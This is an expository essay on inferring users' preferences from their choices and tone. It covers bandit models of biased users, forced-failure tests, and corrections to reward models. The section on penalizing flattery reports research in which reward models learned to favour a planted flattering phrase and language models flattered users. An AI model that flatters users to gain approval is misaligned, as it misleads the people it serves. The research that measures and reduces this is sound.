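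Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out useless ones. Scientists routinely reject contrived theories that fit the data, and wanting short plans while always choosing long ones sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward, and by this measure some useless explanations are among the simplest. One pairs a planner that follows *π* with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a person whose only goal is to do whatever *π* prescribes. Each needs only a few instructions on top of a program for the behaviour itself.

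Preferring the simpler explanation also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we reverse every value in *R* and have the planner pursue the reverse of the reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The explanation that a student wants good marks and mostly acts sensibly is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the student wants bad marks and mostly fails to get them.

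The remaining step is a conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail a reasonable account would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that views of what counts as rational differ between people from different cultures, and even for the same person on different occasions.

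These arguments show that a reasonable account is complicated, but the behaviour is complicated too. If it really comes from preferences and biases, describing them might be the shortest way to reproduce it. A similar argument would count against physicists who use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, and few people would accept that. Simplicity may therefore help identify preferences more than Armstrong and Mindermann allow. However, their result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it alone shows that choosing the simplest explanation won't reliably recover a preference.

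### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People routinely infer one another's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, for example that someone who keeps missing a goal may still want it. They call these normative assumptions, and think they could help machines infer preferences too.

Their own example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want to win money, and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better cards. Calling is the right move either way, even though the two goals are opposites. We could learn more by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume she would act on that knowledge. Knowing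 the steps of her reasoning would also let us tell the two goals apart. An assistant can't observe a user's reasoning. It can ask about it, but the studies in the previous section show how unreliable the answers can be.

Psychological assumptions can even support a conclusion that goes against most of a person's choices. In an experiment from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), 50 people saw an agent go to a doughnut shop more often than to a vegetarian café. Like the researchers' model, most of them still inferred that the agent preferred the café. They apparently inferred how the agent planned, then used that to work out what it would want if immediate rewards didn't tempt it.

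Knowing a person's bias can help an observer infer their preferences. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a person who could reach either of two rewards by passing a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour doesn't show which is larger. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

Economists face the same problem even when they assume that people are rational. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) calculate that a standard model of repeated decisions with 10 situations and 3 possible actions in each has 321 unknowns, which cover the person's preferences, patience and beliefs about consequences. A complete record of behaviour provides only 20 numbers, so economists have to fix some of the unknowns by assumption. For example, researchers were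 able to infer what professional tennis players believe about their serves because they could safely assume that the players want to win.

An observer who knows how patient a person is and how their actions lead to outcomes still can't recover the whole reward from behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour doesn't reveal a part of the reward that depends on the situation and doesn't affect which action is best. In a single choice between two plans, this part is the same for both, so the person's choices could show that they value one plan more than the other, but not whether either is good enough.

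Mistakes that fade are less of a problem than lasting ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. If the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, an observer can do well by assuming that their latest choice is their favourite. But no method can guarantee a good estimate of how strongly they prefer it, because someone who only watches thrillers may like comedies almost as much or hate them. If the person keeps making random errors, and makes small mistakes more often than large ones, an observer can infer the strength of the preference from how often they choose each option.

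These approaches all rely on some assumption about the person's goals, beliefs or errors. An assistant cannot use any of them to determine whether its user has a bias that never fades.

### Users who misperceive their results

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an observer could detect such a bias. Their model is a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines, each with its own unknown payout rate. Each play may win something, and it also gives the gambler a little information about how good that machine is. In the student's case, the machines could be kinds of revision plan, and a win would be a plan that helps.

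The simulated user chooses by Thompson sampling, a method that balances trying new options against repeating good ones. The user counts each option's successes and failures, which imply a range of plausible success rates. In every round, the user draws one rate at random from each option's range, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's count. An option that has succeeded once in two attempts has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is picked again. As the ranges narrow, the user settles on the option that seems best.

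Suppose the user sometimes misperceives the result. They perceive a real success as a success with probability *u*, and a real failure as a success with probability *v*. An option with a real success rate of *μ* then appears to have this rate:

*ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)*

A user might recognise 90% of successes but also mistake 30% of failures for successes. If this user chooses between two options that succeed 50% and 70% of the time, the first will appear to succeed 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of the time, and the second 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%.

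This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs and whose options actually succeed 60% and 72% of the time. Both users have the same chance of picking each option first and, whichever they pick, the same chance of perceiving a success. Their beliefs therefore change in the same way, and the same holds in every later round. Any method that uses only their choices must therefore be wrong at least half the time about one of the two users, however many choices it has.

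In this example, the error does little harm. Both users come to favour the second option, which is better for each of them, so an assistant that copied their choices would serve both well. The bias only shrinks the apparent gap from 20 percentage points to 12, which makes the better option harder to find. But if *u* is smaller than *v*, the ranking reverses. For example, if *u* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.8, the same options appear to succeed 55% and 45% of the time, and the user settles on the worse one.

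Flattery could reverse the ranking in a more realistic way. Biechy and colleagues use the same *u* and *v* for every option, but their proof also works if the rates differ. Suppose flattering answers help the student 50% of the time and plain ones 70%. The student recognizes every answer that helps, but also mistakes 60% of useless flattering answers and 10% of useless plain ones for helpful. Flattering answers then seem to help 80% of the time and plain ones 73%. The student comes to prefer flattery, and nobody could tell from any record of their choices whether flattering answers really do help them more often.

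Biechy and colleagues also simulated users with six combinations of options and biases. Statistical classifiers given up to 500 choices identified the biased users between 49.5% and 50.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, did no better when given the lists of choices, with 48.8% to 50.7% accuracy. Since the proof rules out anything better than guessing, these results mainly confirm that the simulation matches the theory. A more informative result is that an observer who could also see which choices had really succeeded gradually learned which users were biased.

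### The confirmation trap

The biased user described so far misperceives results at a fixed rate. With confirmation bias, the misperception depends on what the user already believes. A student who is sure that they work best under pressure may blame a poor mark on a badly written exam, while a student who doubts this would blame starting late.

In Biechy and colleagues' version, the user recognizes every success but is less likely to notice a failure the more they trust the option. Early successes raise the user's confidence, so they miss more of the later failures and become more confident still. Biechy and colleagues prove that the user has a nonzero chance of staying with an inferior option forever if the user's attention to failures falls fast enough as confidence rises, and if the user doesn't start out thinking it too likely that another option is almost perfect.

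In one simulation, four options succeeded 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Biased users started out expecting the first option to succeed 67% of the time and the others 25%. After 1,000 rounds, 1,824 of the 4,000 biased users were stuck on the first option. Measured against always choosing the best option, biased users had missed 17 times as many successes as unbiased users. The starting beliefs made getting stuck likely, so these figures show how many successes users can miss this way, but not how common the problem is.

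### Exposing a bias with forced failures

An observer who can change the results can sometimes detect a bias that watching alone would miss. If the observer makes the user's favourite option fail every time, an unbiased user notices and soon switches to another, while a user with a strong confirmation bias perceives the failures as successes and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced failures can distinguish the two kinds of user with as small an error as the observer likes, provided the biased user is confident enough in the option at the start.

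The experiment had two versions. In the first, the observer also made the user choose the failing option every round. It took about 16 rounds to tell biased from unbiased users with 95% accuracy, although the proof guaranteed success only after 260. In the second, users chose freely and the observer intervened only when they picked the failing option. This took about 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users (9.6 on average instead of 16.1), because they could stop choosing that option.

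The biased users in this test were extreme. They began by expecting the option to succeed 83% of the time, and at that level of confidence the formula has them notice only one failure in 3,600. The researchers also tried weaker biases, with the other settings unchanged. Detecting users who at first noticed one failure in 12 took 18 rounds in the first version and 34 in the second. With users who noticed one in nine, the second version did not reach the target within 600 rounds. The gentler second version may therefore miss people whose bias is still severe.

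Forced failures may not expose a fixed bias. If *v* is 0, the user never mistakes a failure for a success, so a forced failure looks the same to the biased user and to their unbiased double, and no schedule of forced failures can distinguish them. If *v* is above 0, the two users react differently, but Biechy and colleagues do not calculate by how much.

A milder intervention would be enough to separate the user in the worked example, whose *v* is 0.3, from their double. Suppose the observer turns one in five of the second option's results into failures. The biased user now perceives that option as succeeding 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 30% = 63.6% of the time, which still beats the first option's 60%. For the unbiased user, the rate falls to 0.8 × 72% = 57.6%, so they eventually switch. But this calculation requires knowing the rates for both users. Biechy and colleagues leave two questions open,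 one of which is what interventions would work when the observer doesn't know those rates.

The other open question is whether watching a user's choices could reveal confirmation bias. The proof that watching can't reveal a bias covers only fixed biases. Confirmation bias changes as the user becomes more confident, so an unbiased user with fixed success rates might not be able to produce exactly the same pattern of choices. In that case, a long enough record of choices could reveal the bias without any forced failures.

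Qwen3-4B also received records that included the forced failures. It correctly classified users as biased or unbiased at most 68% of the time when the observer dictated their choices and at most 55% when they chose freely. Its confidence scores were more informative. It scored a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92% of the time with dictated choices and up to 77% with free choices. The model could often rank users correctly but used the wrong threshold for classifying them as biased.

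When Qwen3-4B played the user, it showed a weaker bias than the theory requires. In the confirmation trap, the user must misperceive nearly every failure as they approach certainty. Qwen3-4B was given a history that made it more or less confident and was then told of a failure, which it reported as a success at most 35% of the time. The rate peaked at a confidence of about 83%, although the test went up to 95%. Results from one small model are also weak evidence about people, and none of the experiments involved human users.

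### From choices to conversations

The observer in the proof sees only choices, while an assistant also reads what users write. How much this helps depends on what the words describe. The proof shows that the biased user and their double have the same experiences, as far as either can tell. If both honestly reported every success and failure they perceived, their reports would also match. A message such as "this plan really worked for me" therefore can't show which of them wrote it, even if the user isn't just being polite.

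Users' words help when they carry information about the real result, such as a student's exam mark or a programmer's error message. The assistant is then closer to the observer who could see real outcomes and learned which users were biased. An assistant that can run a programmer's code is in a much better position than one advising on a friendship, where the only evidence of success may be the user's opinion.

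Courtesy adds a second distortion, between what the user perceives and what they write. The formula for a fixed bias applies here too, with satisfaction replacing real success and thanks replacing perceived success. The messages of a user who thanks the assistant out of habit could therefore equally come from a less polite user who was satisfied more often. Messages can still reveal more than choices, because a user can explain what was wrong with an answer, but tone alone adds little.

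Forced failures are a poor solution for a real assistant. To test the student, it would have to supply a long series of useless revision plans, perhaps in the weeks before an exam. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend testing only with consent and when little is at stake. Asking the user directly is much less disruptive, and a later section covers how to do it.

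The result of such a test would also be hard to interpret. A student who has revised the same way for years and got good marks would be right to ignore a few bad weeks, but would look much like someone with confirmation bias. Real users might also persist out of habit, or leave because they were annoyed. An assistant could learn something without such a test by checking whether users notice the mistakes it makes anyway, but it would still need an independent way to find those mistakes.

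Pooling data from many users can help if they share the same conditions. If a revision plan works equally well for everyone, for example, the assistant could estimate its real success rate from the whole group and look for people whose choices don't fit it. But Biechy and colleagues point out that if success rates can vary freely between users, a population of biased users can look exactly like an unbiased one. Pooling therefore requires an assumption about how similar users are, and an assistant that personalizes its answers has reason to expect that they differ.

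## Correcting for tone in data already collected

Using only logged conversations, developers can try to correct for tone by comparing each message with the user's usual tone, checking whether rewriting it in another tone changes what a model infers, or training reward models to ignore features such as flattery. Behaviour alone can't separate a preference from a lasting bias, so each correction depends on an assumption about what tone means.

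### Comparing users with themselves

To judge tone against a personal baseline, an assistant starts with the user's past messages and some sign of which answers worked. It estimates how often this user says thanks after good and bad answers, then uses those rates in Bayes' rule instead of the average ones. For the habitual thanker described earlier, who says thanks after 90% of good answers and 80% of bad ones, a thank-you means little, but a missing one is 2 to 1 evidence of dissatisfaction.

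The rates are hard to estimate because the log records when the user said thanks but not which answers were good. The assistant needs a second sign that depends less on manners, such as whether the user later asks the same question again. Suppose users ask again after 40% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, and this user gets 700 good answers and 300 bad ones. The user then asks again after 155 answers, and gives thanks for 82.3% of those and 87.9% of the rest. If the assistant treated these percentages as the user's real rates of thanks for bad and good answers, it would count a missing thank-you as only 1.5 to 1 evidence of dissatisfaction.

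It can do better if it knows the 40% and 5%. A repeat rate of 15.5% implies that 70% of the answers were good. By Bayes' rule, good answers then make up 23% of those that led to a repeat and 79% of the rest. If *a* is the thanking rate after good answers and *b* the rate after bad ones:

*0.23a + 0.77b = 0.823*

*0.79a + 0.21b = 0.879*

The solution is *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.80, the user's true rates.

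Someone still has to find out how often people repeat a question after good and bad answers, perhaps from programming requests where the code either ran or failed. These rates can't be estimated from the log alone, because it contains only three independent proportions (how often thanks and repeats occur together, separately or not at all). The five unknowns are the share of good answers and the rate of each sign after good and bad answers. With a third sign, such as whether the user copied the answer, there would be seven proportions and seven unknowns. That is generally enough to estimate the rates if the three signs are independent at a given level of satisfaction and the assistant assumes which group of answers is the good one.

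The method also needs a lot of data. In this example, it would take about 1,350 answers for the gap between 82.3% and 87.9% to reach twice its standard error. Few users have histories that long, so an assistant would have to start from average rates and move towards personal ones as evidence accumulates.

Some errors would remain no matter how long the history was. The student with the unwanted timetable said thanks and never asked again, so the answer would look good by both signs. If polite users are also reluctant to ask again, politeness confounds both thanks and repeated requests.

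A user's baseline can also change for reasons unrelated to the answers. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*, found that polite Wikipedia editors were more likely to be elected to a higher status but became less polite afterward. An assistant could allow for such changes by giving recent messages more weight. But if a user slowly became dissatisfied and curt, the assistant would then start to treat the curtness as normal.

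### Rewriting the same message in different tones

A developer can test for the influence of tone without knowing a user's habits. The developer takes a logged message, has a language model rewrite it in several tones, and asks the assistant what the user prefers in each case. If the content is the same, the inferred preference should be too. The developer can also train the assistant to meet this requirement by adding a penalty:

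*loss = prediction error + λ × difference between the inferences from m and m′*

Here *m* is the original message, *m′* is the rewritten one, and *λ* sets how much weight the developer gives to consistency. The penalty applies only when the two inferences differ, so an assistant that drew the same wrong conclusion from both versions would incur none.

Several studies have rewritten prompts this way, though their aim was to test whether tone affects the accuracy of answers, and their results disagree. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), 27 of 36 comparisons involving very rude prompts showed higher accuracy with a neutral or very polite tone, and five showed the reverse. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that rude prompts did better than polite ones, but it compared repeated runs on the same 50 questions, which is weak evidence about other questions. A different study with the same main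 title, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), tested seven tones and found small effects that varied by model.

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same across tones while the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) changes. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy was 88.7% for polite prompts, 87.8% for neutral and 89.0% for rude, but the polite prompts used 14% more tokens than the rude ones. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model would infer the same preferences from polite and rude prompts. The ultimatum-game experiment with insulting altruists came closer to testing this, because it measured the policy the assistant inferred.

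A test that changes only the latest message may also miss most of the effect of tone. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) found that the tone of earlier turns affected the quality of answers more than the tone of the current prompt. To find out how a user's tone affects an inference, a developer would have to rewrite the whole conversation history.

#### How rewriting changes the content

Tone and content are hard to separate even in the instructions for a rewrite. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, used a model to rewrite patients' messages to sound less certain without altering the clinical facts. The permitted hedges included "I think" and "maybe", but also "a bit" and "a little". A patient with "a bit of chest pain" sounds less ill than one with "chest pain", so a doctor could reasonably treat the two messages differently.

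Models also add facts when they rewrite. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' accounts of their illnesses in a style closer to clinical notes. When an account had a distinctive personal voice, 34% of the rewrites gave an age that the patient had not mentioned. Depending on the model, 5% to 39% of rewrites contained invented details. Rewriting still raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points in the 11 models that could do it, so a rewrite can help with a diagnosis and still be a bad test of tone. If a model adds "I'm 45 and rather busy" to a request, the assistant has a new reason to infer that the user prefers short answers.

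Rewriting a text to change its tone can also change the writer's attitude. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports an audit of 15,705 pieces of advice that a model rewrote in a different register, with instructions to keep the verdict and stance. Only 36.5% kept the same persona, such as "Stoic" or "Healer", and 38% of the Stoic ones became Healers. The median length rose from 51 to 116 words. Some of the apparent change in stance may come from the grader, which could have relied on tone to recognize a persona, but that would not easily explain the extra length.

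Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose correcting for such side effects by rewriting twice. Their method, *RATE*, estimates how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of an answer, such as positive sentiment. A model that rewrites a negative answer to be positive may also fix its typos, so comparing the rewrite with the original mixes the two effects. Reber and colleagues have the model turn the rewrite back into a negative answer, then compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typos, so the effect of fixing them cancels out.

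The same correction could work for users' messages. Suppose an assistant estimates a 70% probability that a curt user wants short answers. Its estimate falls to 50% after a polite rewrite of the message, then rises to 62% after a second rewrite makes the message curt again. Comparing the original with the polite rewrite would suggest that tone changes the inference by 20 percentage points. Comparing the two rewrites attributes 12 points to tone and the other 8 to changes that rewriting makes whether the new tone is polite or curt.

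Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. Politeness may well violate the first assumption, because making a message polite often means adding an apology or a reason for asking, while making it curt means removing them. The two rewrites would then differ in content as well as tone, and the method would attribute the whole difference in score to tone.

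Human readers can catch some of these problems. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026), three annotators checked 540 rewritten messages for coherence and for whether they still concerned the same issue. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), people and models read 800 clinical texts, many altered in tone or style, and answered the same three yes-or-no questions about treatment. If a rewrite changes people's decisions as well as the models', it may have altered something relevant. But people can be biased by tone too, so their agreement with a model doesn't prove that either is right.

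### Reward models that ignore selected features

Developers can also try to remove a confound while they train a reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe a confound that arises because the people who rate answers often write the prompts too. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their ratings may learn that everyone who asks about a niche topic, including a frightened patient, likes jargon.

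We can separate the effect of the topic from the rater's taste only if some experts in the data rated answers to ordinary questions and some patients rated answers to niche ones. Statisticians call this requirement overlap. Elsweiler and colleagues found that assistants tend to give curt users shorter answers, so data about tone may lack overlap. If curt users never saw a long answer, no analysis of the log could show how they would have reacted to one.

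Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF to test the effect of overlap. Half of the simulated raters cared about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The researchers varied how often raters judged the type of prompt that matched their goal, from 50% of the time, where there is no confounding, to 100%. They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 examples each and tested them on mismatched cases, such as a rater who cares about helpfulness judging an answer to a harmful request.

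The basic model received the rater's goal as an additional input. Another version first summarized the text without knowing the goal and then used a separate scoring component for each goal. The third version added an adversary, a small network that tries to guess the rater's goal from the summary:

*minimize: rating error − λ × adversary's error*

The adversary learns to identify the type of prompt from the model's summary, while the rest of the model learns to predict ratings from a summary that makes this difficult. This pushes the model to discard clues about prompt type that it would otherwise use in place of the rater's goal. The table shows accuracy on the mismatched cases, where random guessing would give 50%.

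| Training prompts that match the rater's goal | Basic model | Separate scoring | Separate scoring and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary helped most when the confounding was strong but some overlap remained. At 100% confounding, with no overlap, it did not help. It also helped slightly at 50%, where the prompt contains no clue to the goal, so part of its benefit probably comes from something other than removing the confound.

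The main limitation is that every model was given each rater's goal during training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real goals are usually hidden, and suggest inferring them from users' explanations or past behaviour. An assistant that inferred goals from past messages would again have to interpret tone.

#### Penalizing the effect of flattery

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, leave the rater's goal aside and start from a feature that should not affect the reward, such as an answer's length or a flattering phrase. They sort answers into groups by that feature and penalize the reward model if its scores are distributed differently in different groups:

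*loss = −average of ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ × Σ MMD(scores in group i, scores in group j)*

The first part is the usual training objective, which is small when the chosen answer gets a higher score *r* than the rejected one. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ, and the sum runs over all pairs of groups. If the two groups are flattering and plain answers, a large *λ* pushes the model to give both the same distribution of scores.

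If the flattering answers in the data are also better, they deserve higher scores on average, and this correction can wrongly remove that difference. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a "conditional" version, which compares flattering and plain answers separately among the chosen answers and among the rejected ones.

To test both versions, they planted a bias in a small dataset of factual questions in which the user suggested an answer but expressed doubt. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. They trained a Llama 3 8B model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test question. With the standard reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.67% of the questions. That share fell to 62.64% with the penalty and to 19.78% with its conditional version.

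The improvement may be much smaller than it looks, because a single answer without the phrase removes a question from the count. If the phrase appeared independently and equally often for every question, 92.67% would mean that 99.8% of answers contained it, and 19.78% would mean that 96.8% still did. The real rates probably varied between questions, so these figures are only a guide. Still, a model could score well on this measure and flatter the user in most of its answers. In the published template, the user suggested the correct answer, so telling them they were right was accurate. The experiment shows that the penalty can make a model use a stock phrase less often, which is easier than teaching it when to disagree.

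The penalty also had drawbacks in other tests. In a test on film reviews, the researchers made one topic, such as music, a misleading sign of a positive review. The conditional version of the penalty reduced this bias for all three topics, but on reviews that didn't mention the topic, its average accuracy at telling positive from negative was 61%, compared with 74% for the standard reward model. On restaurant reviews, accuracy rose sharply.

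Wang and colleagues have to name the unwanted feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues try to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) by splitting a model's internal summary of an answer in two. Only one part may influence the reward, and training limits how much information it can hold. The other part is trained so that an adversarial model can't predict people's choices from it, which pushes the information relevant to the reward into the first part. The researchers planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" mostly in chosen answers, then tested the reward models on data where the phrase was uninformative. Their model was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than when trained on clean data, while a standard model was 11.4 points less accurate.

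That is a large difference, but a fixed opening phrase is easier to correct for than real flattery, which varies in wording and depends on what the user said. People may also choose answers because they are flattering. Flattery is then a real cause of the choice, and we can't tell from the choices alone that it should be ignored. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) builds that judgment into its training labels. It pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels the result a tie, which trains the reward model to treat their other differences as irrelevant. Someone has to decide which differences to treat this way, and that decision is one of the normative assumptions described in the previous section.

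### Estimating the effect of politeness from text

These experiments all concern the tone of the assistant's answers. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) studies the writer's tone and tests whether polite complaints to an American financial regulator got faster responses. It used 4,000 complaints, with a record of whether the company had dealt with each one within 15 days. An automatic classifier had scored half of the complaints as very polite and half as very impolite.

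Polite complaints may differ from impolite ones in topic or seriousness, so the researchers trained a language model to predict, from a complaint's text and politeness label, whether it would get a timely response. They then compared the model's predictions for each complaint with the label set to polite and to impolite. The raw difference in the chance of a timely response was 3.01 percentage points. Adjusting for the product and company raised it to 4.03, and the full method, which also corrected some politeness labels, gave 10.30. The true effect is unknown, so these estimates mainly show how much the conclusion depends on the adjustment.

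The method assumes that the text contains everything that affects both politeness and the outcome, that readers perceive the politeness the writer intended, and that any kind of complaint could be polite or impolite. In tests with partly simulated data, the estimates quickly became unreliable when the politeness labels were less than 80% accurate. In one deliberately difficult case, the true effect was −15 points. An estimate that ignored the text was +6.3, and the full method reduced this to +0.5 but still missed the negative effect.

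This method is better suited to measuring how much politeness changes what an assistant infers. A complaint's tone can affect the company's response because the company reads the complaint first. An assistant also reads the message before responding, and a developer can see everything it read. Developers could not use the method directly to find out whether polite users are more satisfied, because a user's satisfaction comes before the thank-you and helps cause it, and also depends on things that never appear in the text. Rewriting messages measures the effect of politeness on the assistant more directly, but comparing natural messages avoids the invented ages and altered stances that rewriting can introduce.

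### When tone carries the preference

The main objection to all these corrections is that a user's tone may reflect what they want. Someone who types "next" may want a one-line answer, and an assistant trained to ignore tone would give them the same three-paragraph answer it gives everyone else.

Some indirect evidence supports this. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate descriptions of users who might prefer the chosen or the rejected answer in a preference dataset. In a dataset of advice questions, words such as "to-the-point" and "concise" were typical of the descriptions for rejected answers, and "meticulous" was typical of those for chosen answers. A doctoral student who rated 80 descriptions found both kinds plausible but thought the ones for rejected answers would apply to fewer people. A minority may therefore want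 terse answers that the majority rejects. But these users are hypothetical, generated from the answers, so the study doesn't show that people who want terse answers also write tersely.

The objection is stronger for some inferences than for others. A user's bluntness could well be evidence about how long or formal an answer should be, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they are generous, whether the last answer was correct, or which neighbourhood they would like to live in. A developer could therefore penalize the effect of tone only on inferences of the second kind.

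Even for length, a curt message has several possible explanations, which predict different choices between a short and a long answer.

| Why the user writes curtly | What they should choose |
|---|---|
| They like brevity in general | The short answer, even in conversations where they write politely |
| They are in a hurry or on a phone | The short answer, but only in conversations where they write curtly |
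| The last answer annoyed them | No lasting change in the length they choose, and curtness mainly after poor answers |
| They write to all software this way | The same lengths as polite users |

Votes already collected in Chatbot Arena could show whether people who write curt prompts choose the shorter answer more often. Researchers would have to compare prompts that ask for nearly the same thing, because curt prompts may contain easier questions. They would also need pairs of answers in which the longer one adds no information. If 60% of curt writers and 40% of polite ones chose the shorter answer, 100 votes from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would need repeated votes from the same people to tell whether they generally prefer short answers or were just in a hurry.

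If tone does predict preferred length, an assistant can use it as a weak starting guess. Suppose 60% of users who like short answers write curtly, compared with 40% of those who like long ones. Curtness is then 1.5 to 1 evidence that a user likes short answers, and the assistant should count it only once, however many curt messages the user sends. Suppose also that, when offered two answers, users who like short answers pick the longer one 30% of the time, and users who like long answers pick it 60% of the time. A single choice of the longer answer is then 2 to 1 evidence that the user likes long answers, which outweighs the evidence from tone.

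## Asking users and testing the inference

The corrections in the previous section rely on what users happened to write, but an assistant can also ask users what they want. If it had asked the student which evenings to keep free before writing the timetable, it would have learned more than it could from any analysis of "Great, thanks!", with far less trouble for the student than a series of forced failures. Questions still take up the user's time, and courtesy can distort the answers too, so the assistant needs to choose carefully what it asks and how.

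### Choosing a question

One way to choose is to calculate how much each question would reduce the assistant's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written *H*. It is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information gain of a question *q* is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the user's reply:

*EIG(q) = H(preference) − Σ P(reply | q) × H(preference | reply, q)*

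Suppose the student is equally likely to want free evenings or a full timetable, and the assistant could either ask permission or offer a choice. The rates in the table are invented.

| | "Is it all right if the plan fills every evening?" | "Which of these two timetables would you rather have?" |
|---|---|---|
| Students who want free evenings | 60% say yes | 10% choose the full one |
| Students who like full timetables | 95% say yes | 80% choose the full one |
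| Expected information gain | 0.14 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Chance of then writing the right plan | 67.5% | 85% |

The first question is less informative because many students who want free evenings say yes to avoid objecting. An assistant that doesn't know this will choose the wrong question. If it assumes that only 10% of students who want free evenings would say yes, it calculates a gain of 0.62 bits for the first question and asks that one. It then treats a yes as 9.5 to 1 evidence for a full timetable, when the correct figure is about 1.6 to 1. The calculation favours questions that seem to get clear answers, which can include questions that people answer out of politeness.

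Information can also be useless. If the assistant has no idea which of eight colours the student likes best, asking would gain 3 bits, but the revision plan would stay the same. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, therefore value a question by how much it is expected to improve the result:

*V(q) = expected value of the best answer after the reply − expected value of the best answer now*

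In their example, a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast. The table's material hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue. In the student's case, the best plan now has a 50% chance of being right, so offering the choice is worth 35 percentage points and asking permission is worth 17.5.

### Early experiments with real users

The first experiments with language models left out the calculation and told a model to ask good questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues called this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). They gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences about which articles to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some people answered questions from GPT-4, while others wrote a description of what they wanted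 or, for the articles, labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases.

GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions in all three domains, though the difference in the moral domain could have been chance. The study had only 20 to 30 people for each combination of method and domain, too few to detect small differences. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

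For email addresses, predictions based on people's descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. This person probably hadn't thought of universities until the example came up, which is a good reason for an assistant to ask about specific examples as well as rules.

Questions might also create the preferences they are supposed to measure. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the decisions of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written descriptions, and found no shift. The comparison used the share of yes answers to each test case, so it would miss opposite shifts that cancelled out.

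Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added a calculation for choosing which question to ask. Their system, OPEN, has GPT-4 list ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate statistical model tracks how much weight the reader might give each feature and picks the pair of options with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns this pair into an ordinary question with two sample articles, and the statistical model updates the weights after the reader replies.

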